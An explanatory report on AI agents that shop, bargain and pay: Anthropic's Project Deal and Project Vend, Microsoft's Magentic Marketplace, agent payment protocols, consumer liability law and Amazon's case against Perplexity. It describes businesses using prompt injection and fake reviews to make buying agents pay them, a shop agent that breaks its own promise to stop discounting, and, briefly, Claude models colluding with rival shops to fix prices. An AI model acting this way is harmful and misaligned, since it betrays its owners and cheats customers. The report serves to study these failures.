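Buyers with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. The study's design explains part of that gap, because a buyer with $700 needs a discount of at least 30 per cent to buy a $1,000 phone. Still, an owner might do better to tell the agent what the product is worth to them instead of how much money they have. Some weaker models instead kept bargaining up to the 30-round limit, even after the seller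 had named a final price.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much a weaker agent costs its owner. Their baseline was the price DeepSeek-R1 agreed when it negotiated with itself. Weaker models that bought from R1 paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weaker models that sold to R1 received 7 to 14 per cent less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the homes in the sample. On a home at that price, 2 per cent is almost $30,000.

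In Project Deal, by contrast, a weak model cost buyers and sellers roughly the same. A likely reason for the difference is that the products in Zhu and colleagues' study had a retail price that both sides knew. When R1 bargained with itself, the average discount was only about 6 per cent, so even a buyer who paid the full retail price would not lose much. A seller with a weak agent could be pushed much further below that price. A published price may protect people with weak buying agents, although some buyers still overpaid.

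### A shop whose customers talked it into bad terms

The agents in Project Deal bargained with other agents on behalf of colleagues who had little reason to cheat. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, people tried to take advantage of the agent. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine competition, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, and was instructed to make a profit.

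Employees soon persuaded the agent to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give some items away. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, and others then asked for cubes too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold many at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

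The agent did not reliably correct its mistakes when people pointed them out. One employee noted that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

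Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but it changed several things at once and cannot say how much each contributed. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

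A second agent, which acted as chief executive and whose approval was required for financial decisions, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it started, and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. This small case of common-model risk suggests that an agent is a poor supervisor for a copy of itself.

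The shop's agents also remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. In another case, an employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper then announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

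Newer versions of Claude are not necessarily too generous. In Andon Labs' simulations, they have colluded with rival shops to fix prices. This tendency could make them better at refusing discounts, but it would not make them safer for customers.

### How far Project Deal's results apply elsewhere

The most obvious weakness of Project Deal is that its participants were 69 volunteers from one AI company, spending money their employer gave them. This limits what the trial can show about other markets, though it does not explain the gap between Opus and Haiku, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs. Colleagues who will see each other at work have reasons to be fair, and some told their agents to be fair. Strangers might use their agents more aggressively, which could widen the gap, but they might also set stricter limits if their own savings were at stake, which could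 narrow it.

Both models also came from Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues found unequal results with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the problem is not specific to Claude. But their evidence comes from a simulation with older models and no real purchases. Neither study measures the gap between today's leading models, which may be more evenly matched than Opus and Haiku were.

Another concern is that Anthropic designed the trial, supplied the agents and analysed the results. It sells both models, so it benefits from evidence that the more capable one gets better deals and that agents can run a market at all. However, it also reported an unfavourable finding, that users of its smaller model did worse without seeming to notice, and it published the statistical details that let readers question its conclusions about instructions.

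The other two studies also had industry connections. OpenAI gave the MIT competition access to its models, and one of Zhu's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. An independent team could repeat Project Deal with strangers, models from several companies and participants' own money. The team could also assign the bargaining instructions at random, which Anthropic did not do.

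## A simulated marketplace of buying and selling agents: Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

An agent that bargains well can still serve its owner badly if it deals with the wrong seller. In an online market, many sellers may compete for one order, so a buying agent has to find them, compare their offers and choose one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, to study how well agents do this. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which released the software for anyone to use.

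### From search to payment

The main experiments had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, all run by language models. In one version the customers ordered food from Mexican restaurants, and in the other they hired contractors for work on their homes. An order went through five steps:

1. **Registration.** Each agent registers with the marketplace under a name, and businesses add a short description. Agents can then ask the marketplace which actions it allows.
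2. **Search.** The customer's agent writes a query, for example for a restaurant that serves flautas and has live music. The marketplace returns names and descriptions.
3. **Messages.** The customer's agent asks businesses about anything the descriptions leave out, such as prices or parking. The business agents do not know the customer's budget or preferences unless the agent reveals them.
4. **Proposals.** A business agent sends an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
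5. **Payment.** The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The payments were simulated, so the experiments did not test the payment systems that real agents would need. The rules also let an agent pay as soon as the first proposal arrived.

### What one order is worth

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, and an order that lacked any of them was worthless. The researchers calculated the customer's utility, or net benefit, as

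utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose a customer wants two dishes that cost $20 together on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The value is $40, and the agent could do the following:

| Choice | Price | Has both amenities? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
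| Restaurant A | $18 | Yes | 40 − 18 = $22 |
| Restaurant B | $21 | Yes | 40 − 21 = $19 |
| Restaurant C | $16 | No live music | 0 − 16 = −$16 |
| No order | – | – | $0 |

Choosing B instead of A leaves the customer $3 worse off, while choosing C leaves them $38 worse off. By this measure, an agent can therefore lose much more by placing an order that does not fit the customer's request than by paying a little too much.

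Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed orders. It excludes the businesses' profits, so a higher price lowers consumer welfare even though the business gains what the customer loses.

### Good choices from a short list, worse ones from a long list

The researchers first gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. Under this ideal search, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. Bansal and colleagues name these models as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

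Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and work through pages of ten results. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still beat two simple programs, one that picked at random among businesses that sold the right items and one that picked the cheapest of them without checking amenities. Performance fell further for smaller models that anyone can download. Qwen3-14B did poorly under both kinds of search, sometimes stopping before it had paid or buying without any clear criteria.

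Next, the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model they tested this way, though they had expected it to rise. The table gives approximate figures from Microsoft's post. The highest possible total welfare was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
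| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 10–15 |

The figure for GPT-5 comes from the post's chart and matches the 44 per cent decline that Bansal and colleagues report, although the final total in the post's text is $1,400. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the result may understate its ability.

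For customers whose agent was Claude Sonnet 4, welfare fell from about $18 to $6 each. With prices like those in the example, that could happen if 30 more customers in every 100 received orders that did not match their requests, or if 60 more received nothing. Microsoft reports that this model often contacted businesses that did not offer what the customer wanted.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini contacted far more but still did worse than it did with a short list. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses add to the text an agent has to keep track of and make it more likely that the first proposals to arrive will be poor.

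The market's design probably contributed to the decline too. The researchers created three candidate businesses for each customer and made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's. Most of the extra results were therefore unlikely to be better, and mainly gave agents more chances to make mistakes. In a real city, the hundredth restaurant might be the best one. The researchers doubt that the decline is inherent to such markets.

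### First-proposal bias

An agent has a first-proposal bias if it tends to accept the first offer it receives, whatever might come later. The researchers measured this by recording whether customers' agents paid for the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Without a bias, each would win about a third of the time. Microsoft's post gives these results:

| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
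|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Gagan Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the talk *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal summed up the lesson for businesses as "speed beats quality".

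The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 15 purchases. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 14 times out of 15, its true rate could be from about 68 to almost 100 per cent. The advantage was also smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor's proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third contractor's 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

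The test counted which proposal won, not how much the customer lost. Taking the first of three equally good offers does no harm and saves time. To see what an agent gives up when offers differ, suppose that all of them fit and their prices are spread evenly between $16 and $24. The lowest of *n* offers then costs, on average,

16 + 8 / (*n* + 1) dollars.

An agent that takes the first offer pays $20 on average, one that waits for three pays $18, and one that waits for ten pays about $16.70. Most of the saving comes from the first few offers, so an agent would not have to wait for every offer.

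The researchers had already told every agent to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. Agents that accepted the first proposal without seeing another could not check whether its price was the lowest.

A separate experiment tested for position bias, a preference for a particular place in a list of search results. The agents chose among three businesses that differed only in their place on the list. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each place about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57 per cent of the time in the restaurant market and 67 per cent in the contractor market.

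### What sellers would do about it

Suppose three restaurants each charge $20 for an order that costs them $12, and each replies first a third of the time. There are 100 customers. In one market the agents choose the first proposal 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. In the other market they choose the cheapest proposal, and pick at random if prices are equal. One restaurant considers a change:

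| What the restaurant does | Agents favour the first proposal | Agents choose the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 33 orders, $267 profit | 33 orders, $267 profit |
| Cuts its price to $18 | 33 orders, $200 profit | 100 orders, $600 profit |
| Always replies first, at $20 | 90 orders, $720 profit | 33 orders, $267 profit |

When agents favour the first proposal, the price cut brings in no extra customers and loses $2 on every order. Replying first is worth another $453, so the restaurant would spend up to that much on faster software. Its rivals have the same reason to spend. If all three became equally fast, each would be back to about 33 orders and still have to pay for the software.

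The fastest restaurant could also raise its price to $24, which would earn it $1,080 if agents kept accepting its proposals. The agents in the experiment knew the average price of what they wanted, so they might have refused, but the proposal test did not measure how high a price they would accept. A business in a hurry might also send its proposal before finding out what the customer needs, leading to more unsuitable orders.

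### Manipulation by businesses

Businesses can also try to win orders by deceiving the agents. Bansal and colleagues refer to six manipulation strategies, but one of these was an honest description that served as a comparison. In the other five, a business added one of the following to its description:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
- warnings that competitors were unsafe
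- a simple prompt injection that told agents to choose this business
- a stronger prompt injection that combined a fake emergency with invented scandals about competitors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well except against the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. Bansal and colleagues also count GPT-4.1 as resistant, although a chart caption in Microsoft's post describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

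Prompt injection led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send all their payments to the manipulator. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid manipulators more often when the description contained invented awards or reviews.

Newer small models still respond to sales talk. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between software tools whose providers write the descriptions. Adding several phrases of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points with both GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. The agents gave checkable claims no more weight than praise, and praise sometimes led them to choose tools that could not do the job. A warning in the agents' instructions changed the behaviour of only one of the five models that received it.

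Two other studies offer ways to measure such influence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the effect of a marketing cue as the price increase it can offset. If an agent is as likely to buy a kettle labelled "bestseller" at $22 as the same kettle without the label at $20, the label is worth $2 to the seller. Different models responded to cues in partly similar ways, so one well-chosen phrase could sway agents from several companies. *CAVEAT* (2026) gives agents every shopping task twice, once in an ordinary online shop and once in a shop that uses eight common ways of steering customers, so any difference in their choices must come from the steering.

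### How far the findings carry

Several features of the study limit what it shows about real markets. The researchers generated the customers and businesses artificially, and tested models from 2025 or earlier. They ran each experiment only five times. They had no human shoppers for comparison, and people often take the first acceptable offer too.

The agents did not learn from one order to the next, and learning could make the problems smaller or larger. In a real market, customers could avoid a restaurant after a bad meal and warn others in reviews. But businesses could also learn which phrases or reply times win the most orders.

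Researchers have since built markets in which agents keep their memories. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates 100 agents that buy and sell second-hand goods for 30 days. The agents run on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, and the goods come from a sample of real eBay listings. The simulation then switches 20 of the agents to a different model and continues for a week, which shows how the new model behaves in a market that already has a history. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers know the true quality of their goods and buyers learn it only after paying. Both sides remember earlier rounds, so the researchers can study how reputations and warranties affect sellers' honesty.

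The customers' needs in Magentic Marketplace were also unusually simple. Any order that met the requirements had the same value, so the best one was always the cheapest. Real customers often have to weigh price against quality, and rarely tell an agent exactly how. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models pairs of hotels based on real New York properties and inferred the models' preferences from their bookings. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked hotels averaging $247 a night, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini booked hotels averaging $393.

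Closely related models also valued hotel ratings differently. At a typical price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4's choices implied that one more point in a hotel's guest rating (out of ten) was worth $107, while the choices of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, implied $500. Published estimates for people range from $0 to about $60, although those studies measured somewhat different things. The welfare measure in Magentic Marketplace cannot detect this kind of mismatch between an agent's preferences and its owner's.

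### Whether the biases have shrunk

No one appears to have published a repeat of the first-proposal test with models from 2026. The newer studies measure related behaviour, with mixed results.

Stronger models now seem fairly safe from position bias when the options differ. Kireyev found that only five of the 28 models, all small and freely downloadable, chose the first hotel regardless of what was on offer, at rates of 88 to 100 per cent. Position can still affect the choice when two options are identical. In *Advertising to Agents*, the first of two identical tools had a share about 72 percentage points higher with GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, while Claude favoured the second. Both GPT models paid attention to price and quality in Kireyev's test, which suggests that they fall back on position when the options are otherwise the same. The customer loses nothing in that case, but a seller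 at the bottom of the list still loses orders.

Kireyev's test leaves the question of first proposals open, because his models saw both hotels at once, while the agents in Magentic Marketplace had to decide whether to wait for an offer that might never come.

Newer models still accept poor deals. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers negotiating with a single seller. The score is the share of the available gain that the agent wins for its owner. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $90 scores 0.25. All the models scored at or near zero, so they agreed to prices close to the most their owners would pay. Telling the agents to push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, or $4.80 in the example above. With only one seller, the test could not show whether the agents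 would compare offers.

First offers also influence agents in markets where both sides post prices for everyone to see. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer pulled later offers towards it, including those from the opposite side of the market, which had no need to match it. A fast seller could therefore affect the price even if it does not win the order.

### Changing the market or changing the model

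One remedy is a market rule that no agent can accept a proposal until several have arrived. The marketplace could give businesses 30 seconds to reply and keep their proposals sealed so that they cannot match each other's prices. Ordinary software would remove proposals that lack a required item or amenity. The customer's agent would then see the rest together, and a restaurant that replied after two seconds would have no advantage over one that took twenty.

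Such a rule could replace first-proposal bias with position bias, because the marketplace has to show the proposals in some order. The marketplace could randomise the order, or sort by price if price is all that matters. It should also keep the list short, given how badly some agents handled 100 search results. A marketplace might not want such a rule, since it could sell businesses faster access or a better place on the list.

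Bansal and colleagues did not test a waiting period, but other experiments show how to compare such rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) places language-model traders in a call market, which collects bids and asks before matching them, and in markets where one side posts take-it-or-leave-it prices. Its software lowers any bid above the item's value to the buyer.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that well-designed rules would work. It studies systems that assign participants to places according to their stated preferences. Rules under which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences worked even better with language-model agents than with people. When the rules rewarded misstating preferences, the agents did so thoroughly. Agents are therefore likely to use loopholes in a marketplace's rules.

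The alternative is to train better agents. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent trained by reinforcement learning to compare buyers and delay agreement until the best one had raised its offer. It contacted 2.4 buyers on average and did better than GPT-5.1, which contacted 3.8 but sold to the buyer with the largest budget only 46.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers did not control the first offers, the buyer with the largest budget made the highest opening offer in 63.7 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 might therefore have done better by collecting every opening offer and dealing with the highest bidder.

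An owner could protect themselves without waiting for either remedy by adding ordinary code around the agent that blocks payment until three proposals have arrived or a minute has passed. But sellers will keep competing on speed if most other agents still take the first offer.

In the restaurant example, the price cut to $18 becomes worthwhile once more than about 17 per cent of customers have agents that choose the cheapest proposal. But always replying first remains more profitable than cutting the price until that share passes about 61 per cent. A few careful owners could therefore bring back some competition on price, but ending the competition to reply first would take a large majority of them or a rule for the whole market.

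## How agents pay, and who is liable when a purchase goes wrong

The customers in Microsoft's marketplace paid with simulated money, so nobody had to resolve a bad purchase. When an agent spends real money, the shop needs evidence that a person agreed to the order, and the bank needs to know whom to believe if that person later disputes it.

Google announced one system for agent payments, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

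### Buying running shoes for at most £80

Suppose a person asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most £80 and then goes to work. The steps below follow two AP2 documents, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the longer *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The steps depend on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

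1. **The person signs the limits.** The agent repeats back what it has understood, for example "new running shoes, size 8, at most £80 with delivery, paid by debit card". The person approves this on a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, and confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the conditions for the goods, and the Payment Mandate contains the budget and the permitted card. Both include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
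2. **The shop signs the order.** The agent finds a pair for £76, and the shop sends it a signed order with the items and the price.
3. **The agent signs the purchase.** It creates two "closed" mandates, one accepting this order and one authorising a payment of £76 for it. A hash, a short code computed from the order's text, ties both to the order. Changing a single digit in the order would produce a different hash.
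4. **The credential provider checks the payment.** This company, for example a digital wallet, supplies the card details. It checks that £76 is within the budget and then releases a payment credential for the purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
5. **The shop checks the order and takes the money.** It compares the order with the person's conditions, and its payment processor charges the card. The shop and the processor each issue a receipt.

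If the person is available, they can approve the finished order themselves, so the open mandates are unnecessary. A shop that is unsure what the person wants can also require them to come back and confirm.

The bank that issued the card sees the amount and the shop, as with any card payment. It may also receive the Payment Mandate and a signal that an agent was involved, and it can ask the person to confirm the payment. But the Checkout Mandate goes to the shop, so the bank does not normally learn what the person bought.

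### What the records prove in a dispute

| Record | Who signs it | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The person | The conditions, budget and card the person approved | Whether the conditions captured what they wanted |
| Order | The shop | What the shop promised, and at what price | Whether the goods match the promise |
| Closed mandates | The agent | That this agent accepted the order and the payment | Why it chose this offer |
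| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | Whether each accepted the mandate it received | Whether the goods arrived |

The records can be used to detect an agent that tries to spend too much. If the agent chose a £95 pair, the credential provider would compare the payment with the £80 budget and refuse it. The records can also be used to detect a shop that changes the order afterwards, because the new order would not match the hash.

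These checks do not catch an agent that stays within its limits but is deceived by a seller. A seller might offer shoes worth £15 for £76 and add invented reviews or hidden commands to the description, tactics that worked on some models in Magentic Marketplace. The shoes are new, the right size and under £80, so the order passes every check. In a dispute, the seller could use the records to show that the agent accepted an order that met the person's conditions.

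The two kinds of condition also get different protection. A company other than the shop checks the budget, but the shop itself checks whether its goods meet the person's conditions, so a dishonest shop could approve anything. Someone else can repeat the shop's check later, but only if the condition was precise enough to test, such as "size 8" rather than "good for running".

Another weakness is that the specification does not cover how the agent turns a person's request into a mandate. If the person wanted trail shoes but approved "running shoes" without thinking, the signature proves only that they approved those words. The specification also accepts a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the person's own, in which case the record is only as reliable as that provider.

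An agent must not present the same open mandates to a second shop unless the first has rejected them. Otherwise it could make two purchases with permission for one. But one shop cannot see what the agent has sent to another, so the credential provider is probably best placed to enforce this rule.

AP2 leaves others to decide how long companies must keep the records, how a bank obtains them and who wins a dispute. The records can show much of what happened, but the law and the card networks' rules determine who pays.

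### Other ways for agents to pay

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In its original form, a person confirmed an order inside ChatGPT, and Stripe issued a token that worked only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop could refuse the order; otherwise, it charged the customer through its own payment provider. Because the person approved each purchase, this form of the protocol was closest to the version of AP2 in which the person is present.

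Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly helps shops tell approved agents from other bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key Visa has on record. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens that replace the card number. Each token is tied to a particular agent and the customer's permission.

These schemes may converge. A FIDO Alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing common specifications for purchases by agents, starting from technical contributions by Google and Mastercard.

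x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, serves programs that pay each other for API calls. Its name comes from 402, the web's long-unused code for "payment required". A program asks a server for a piece of data, such as a weather forecast. The server replies with a price, perhaps a tenth of a cent, and an address for the money. The program signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar), and repeats the request. Once the server or a company working for it has checked the payment, the server sends the data.

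| System | Who identifies the agent | Who can stop a payment | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The person or an approved provider, by signing a mandate that contains the agent's key | The credential provider, card network, card issuer or shop | Depends on the payment method; for cards, as below |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The platform that runs the agent | The person, shop, payment processor or card issuer | Yes, through a refund or chargeback |
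| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The card network, which registers agents | The card network, card issuer or shop | Yes, through a refund or chargeback |
| x402 | Nobody by default; the seller sees only a wallet address | The owner's wallet software, before it signs; the seller, by refusing | Only if the seller sends the money back |

In a chargeback, the buyer's bank reclaims the money from the shop's bank under the card network's rules. x402 has no such procedure, so its users depend more on controls that act before the payment. The owner needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment, because a faulty program that buys the same one-cent forecast 10,000 times spends $100 without making a single payment that looks wrong. Developers can also combine x402 with AP2, which provides sample code for x402 payments under a signed mandate.

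Claims about how many people use these systems can be misleading. A million x402 payments of a tenth of a cent total only $1,000, and a developer's test payment to their own second wallet counts the same as a real customer's payment. Partner lists and download figures don't measure purchases. A useful figure would be the total value of payments between unrelated parties, after refunds.

### Whether the person authorised the payment

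US and UK law both protect people against unauthorised payments, but lawmakers wrote the rules to deal with human thieves and careless relatives. *The Next Wave Arrives*, published in September 2025 by the US research organisation FinRegLab, warns that the usual ways of resolving payment errors may apply differently depending on the circumstances, which makes consumers more likely to bear losses.

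For debit cards and bank transfers in the United States, Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. But a payment does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the customer gave the card or login. Under the official commentary, if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what the customer allowed, the customer bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank that the person could no longer make payments.

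A court could treat an agent like that co-worker, or as a tool the customer used to make the payment personally, and the customer would probably lose either way.

US credit cards offer more protection. Regulation Z limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. It also lets customers dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed, even if they authorised the payment.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank. If the customer denies this, evidence that someone used their card or login is not necessarily enough for the bank to prove consent.

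It is debatable whether signing an open mandate counts as consent to a payment that does not exist yet. Subscriptions support the bank's case that it does, because people consent to them in advance and don't approve each later payment. A customer could reply that they had agreed to a particular kind of purchase and this was not one, in which case the dispute would depend heavily on the mandate's limits.

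The table shows the likely results under the existing wording, though courts could decide differently.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its limits but bought bad shoes | Authorised | Authorised, but the customer may be able to dispute the goods | Authorised; the customer must rely on other rights |
| The agent paid £95 despite a limit of £80 | Customer probably bears the loss | Depends on whether the agent appeared to have authority | Customer has a good argument that they did not consent |
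| A criminal stole the card details from the agent and used them | Unauthorised; the customer's loss is limited if they report it promptly | Unauthorised; the customer loses at most $50 | Unauthorised; the customer loses at most £35 unless they were grossly negligent |

Prompt injection falls between these cases. If planted text makes an agent send money to a criminal, the customer's own agent has made the payment using the customer's login, but the customer did not intend it. UK banks must generally reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Those rules are written for cases where a person is deceived, and it is unclear whether they would apply when only the agent is.

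A customer who authorised a payment for a bad purchase still has rights against the shop. A UK buyer can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery and return the shoes. If the buyer paid by credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes the card company liable for the shop's broken promises, but only if the item cost more than £100. The £76 shoes don't qualify, so if the seller disappeared, the buyer would have to hope for a chargeback.

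The company behind the agent might also pay. Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as damage, loss and price drops, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The cover could help a disappointed shopper, but it is one company's promise, and it would repay little of the loss if an agent emptied a savings account.

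### Amazon's case against Perplexity

All these rules assume that the shop is willing to deal with the agent. Amazon did not want to deal with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log into a person's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add a "user-agent string" (the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

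Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*.

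On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the outcome depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the users, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

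The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its contract with users. Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

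Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December 2026 a federal judge dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court had reasoned that users reached Amazon through their own computers. If the mobile version worked differently, for example by sending requests through Perplexity's servers, that reasoning might not protect it.

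Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should act openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also raises security concerns. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 and made similar complaints, saying that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed Amazon's personalised pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

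Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose which AI they use. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, so it could lose a lot of revenue if agents do the browsing. Civil-liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

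The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, notes that websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more control than they need. If every site could set its own legally binding ban, ordinary people might break the law by accident. They could also face claims, because the court that protected Perplexity identified the company's users as the ones who accessed the site.

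The dispute also shows why technical standards for identifying agents may not be enough. A shop can easily block an agent that identifies itself honestly, so the agent's developer has a reason to let it pass as a person. Visa's signatures can prove an agent's identity, but they do not give it a right to use the shop.

### Banks that keep outside agents out

Several large US banks took a similar position in October 2026. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) sets out the differences:

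| Firm | What it does about outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in with a customer's password | Reading data such as balances through approved services |
| Citigroup | Does not let agents log in or make transactions | Limited reading of data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that let agents read data but not move money |
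| Wells Fargo | Permits agents at the customer's own risk, but may restrict them at any time | Agents may act in the account |

The banks' main argument is that letting an agent log in with a customer's password is insecure. The bank's systems treat the agent as the customer, so it can do everything the customer can, with no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. Sharing a password also undermines extra login checks meant to confirm that the real customer is there.

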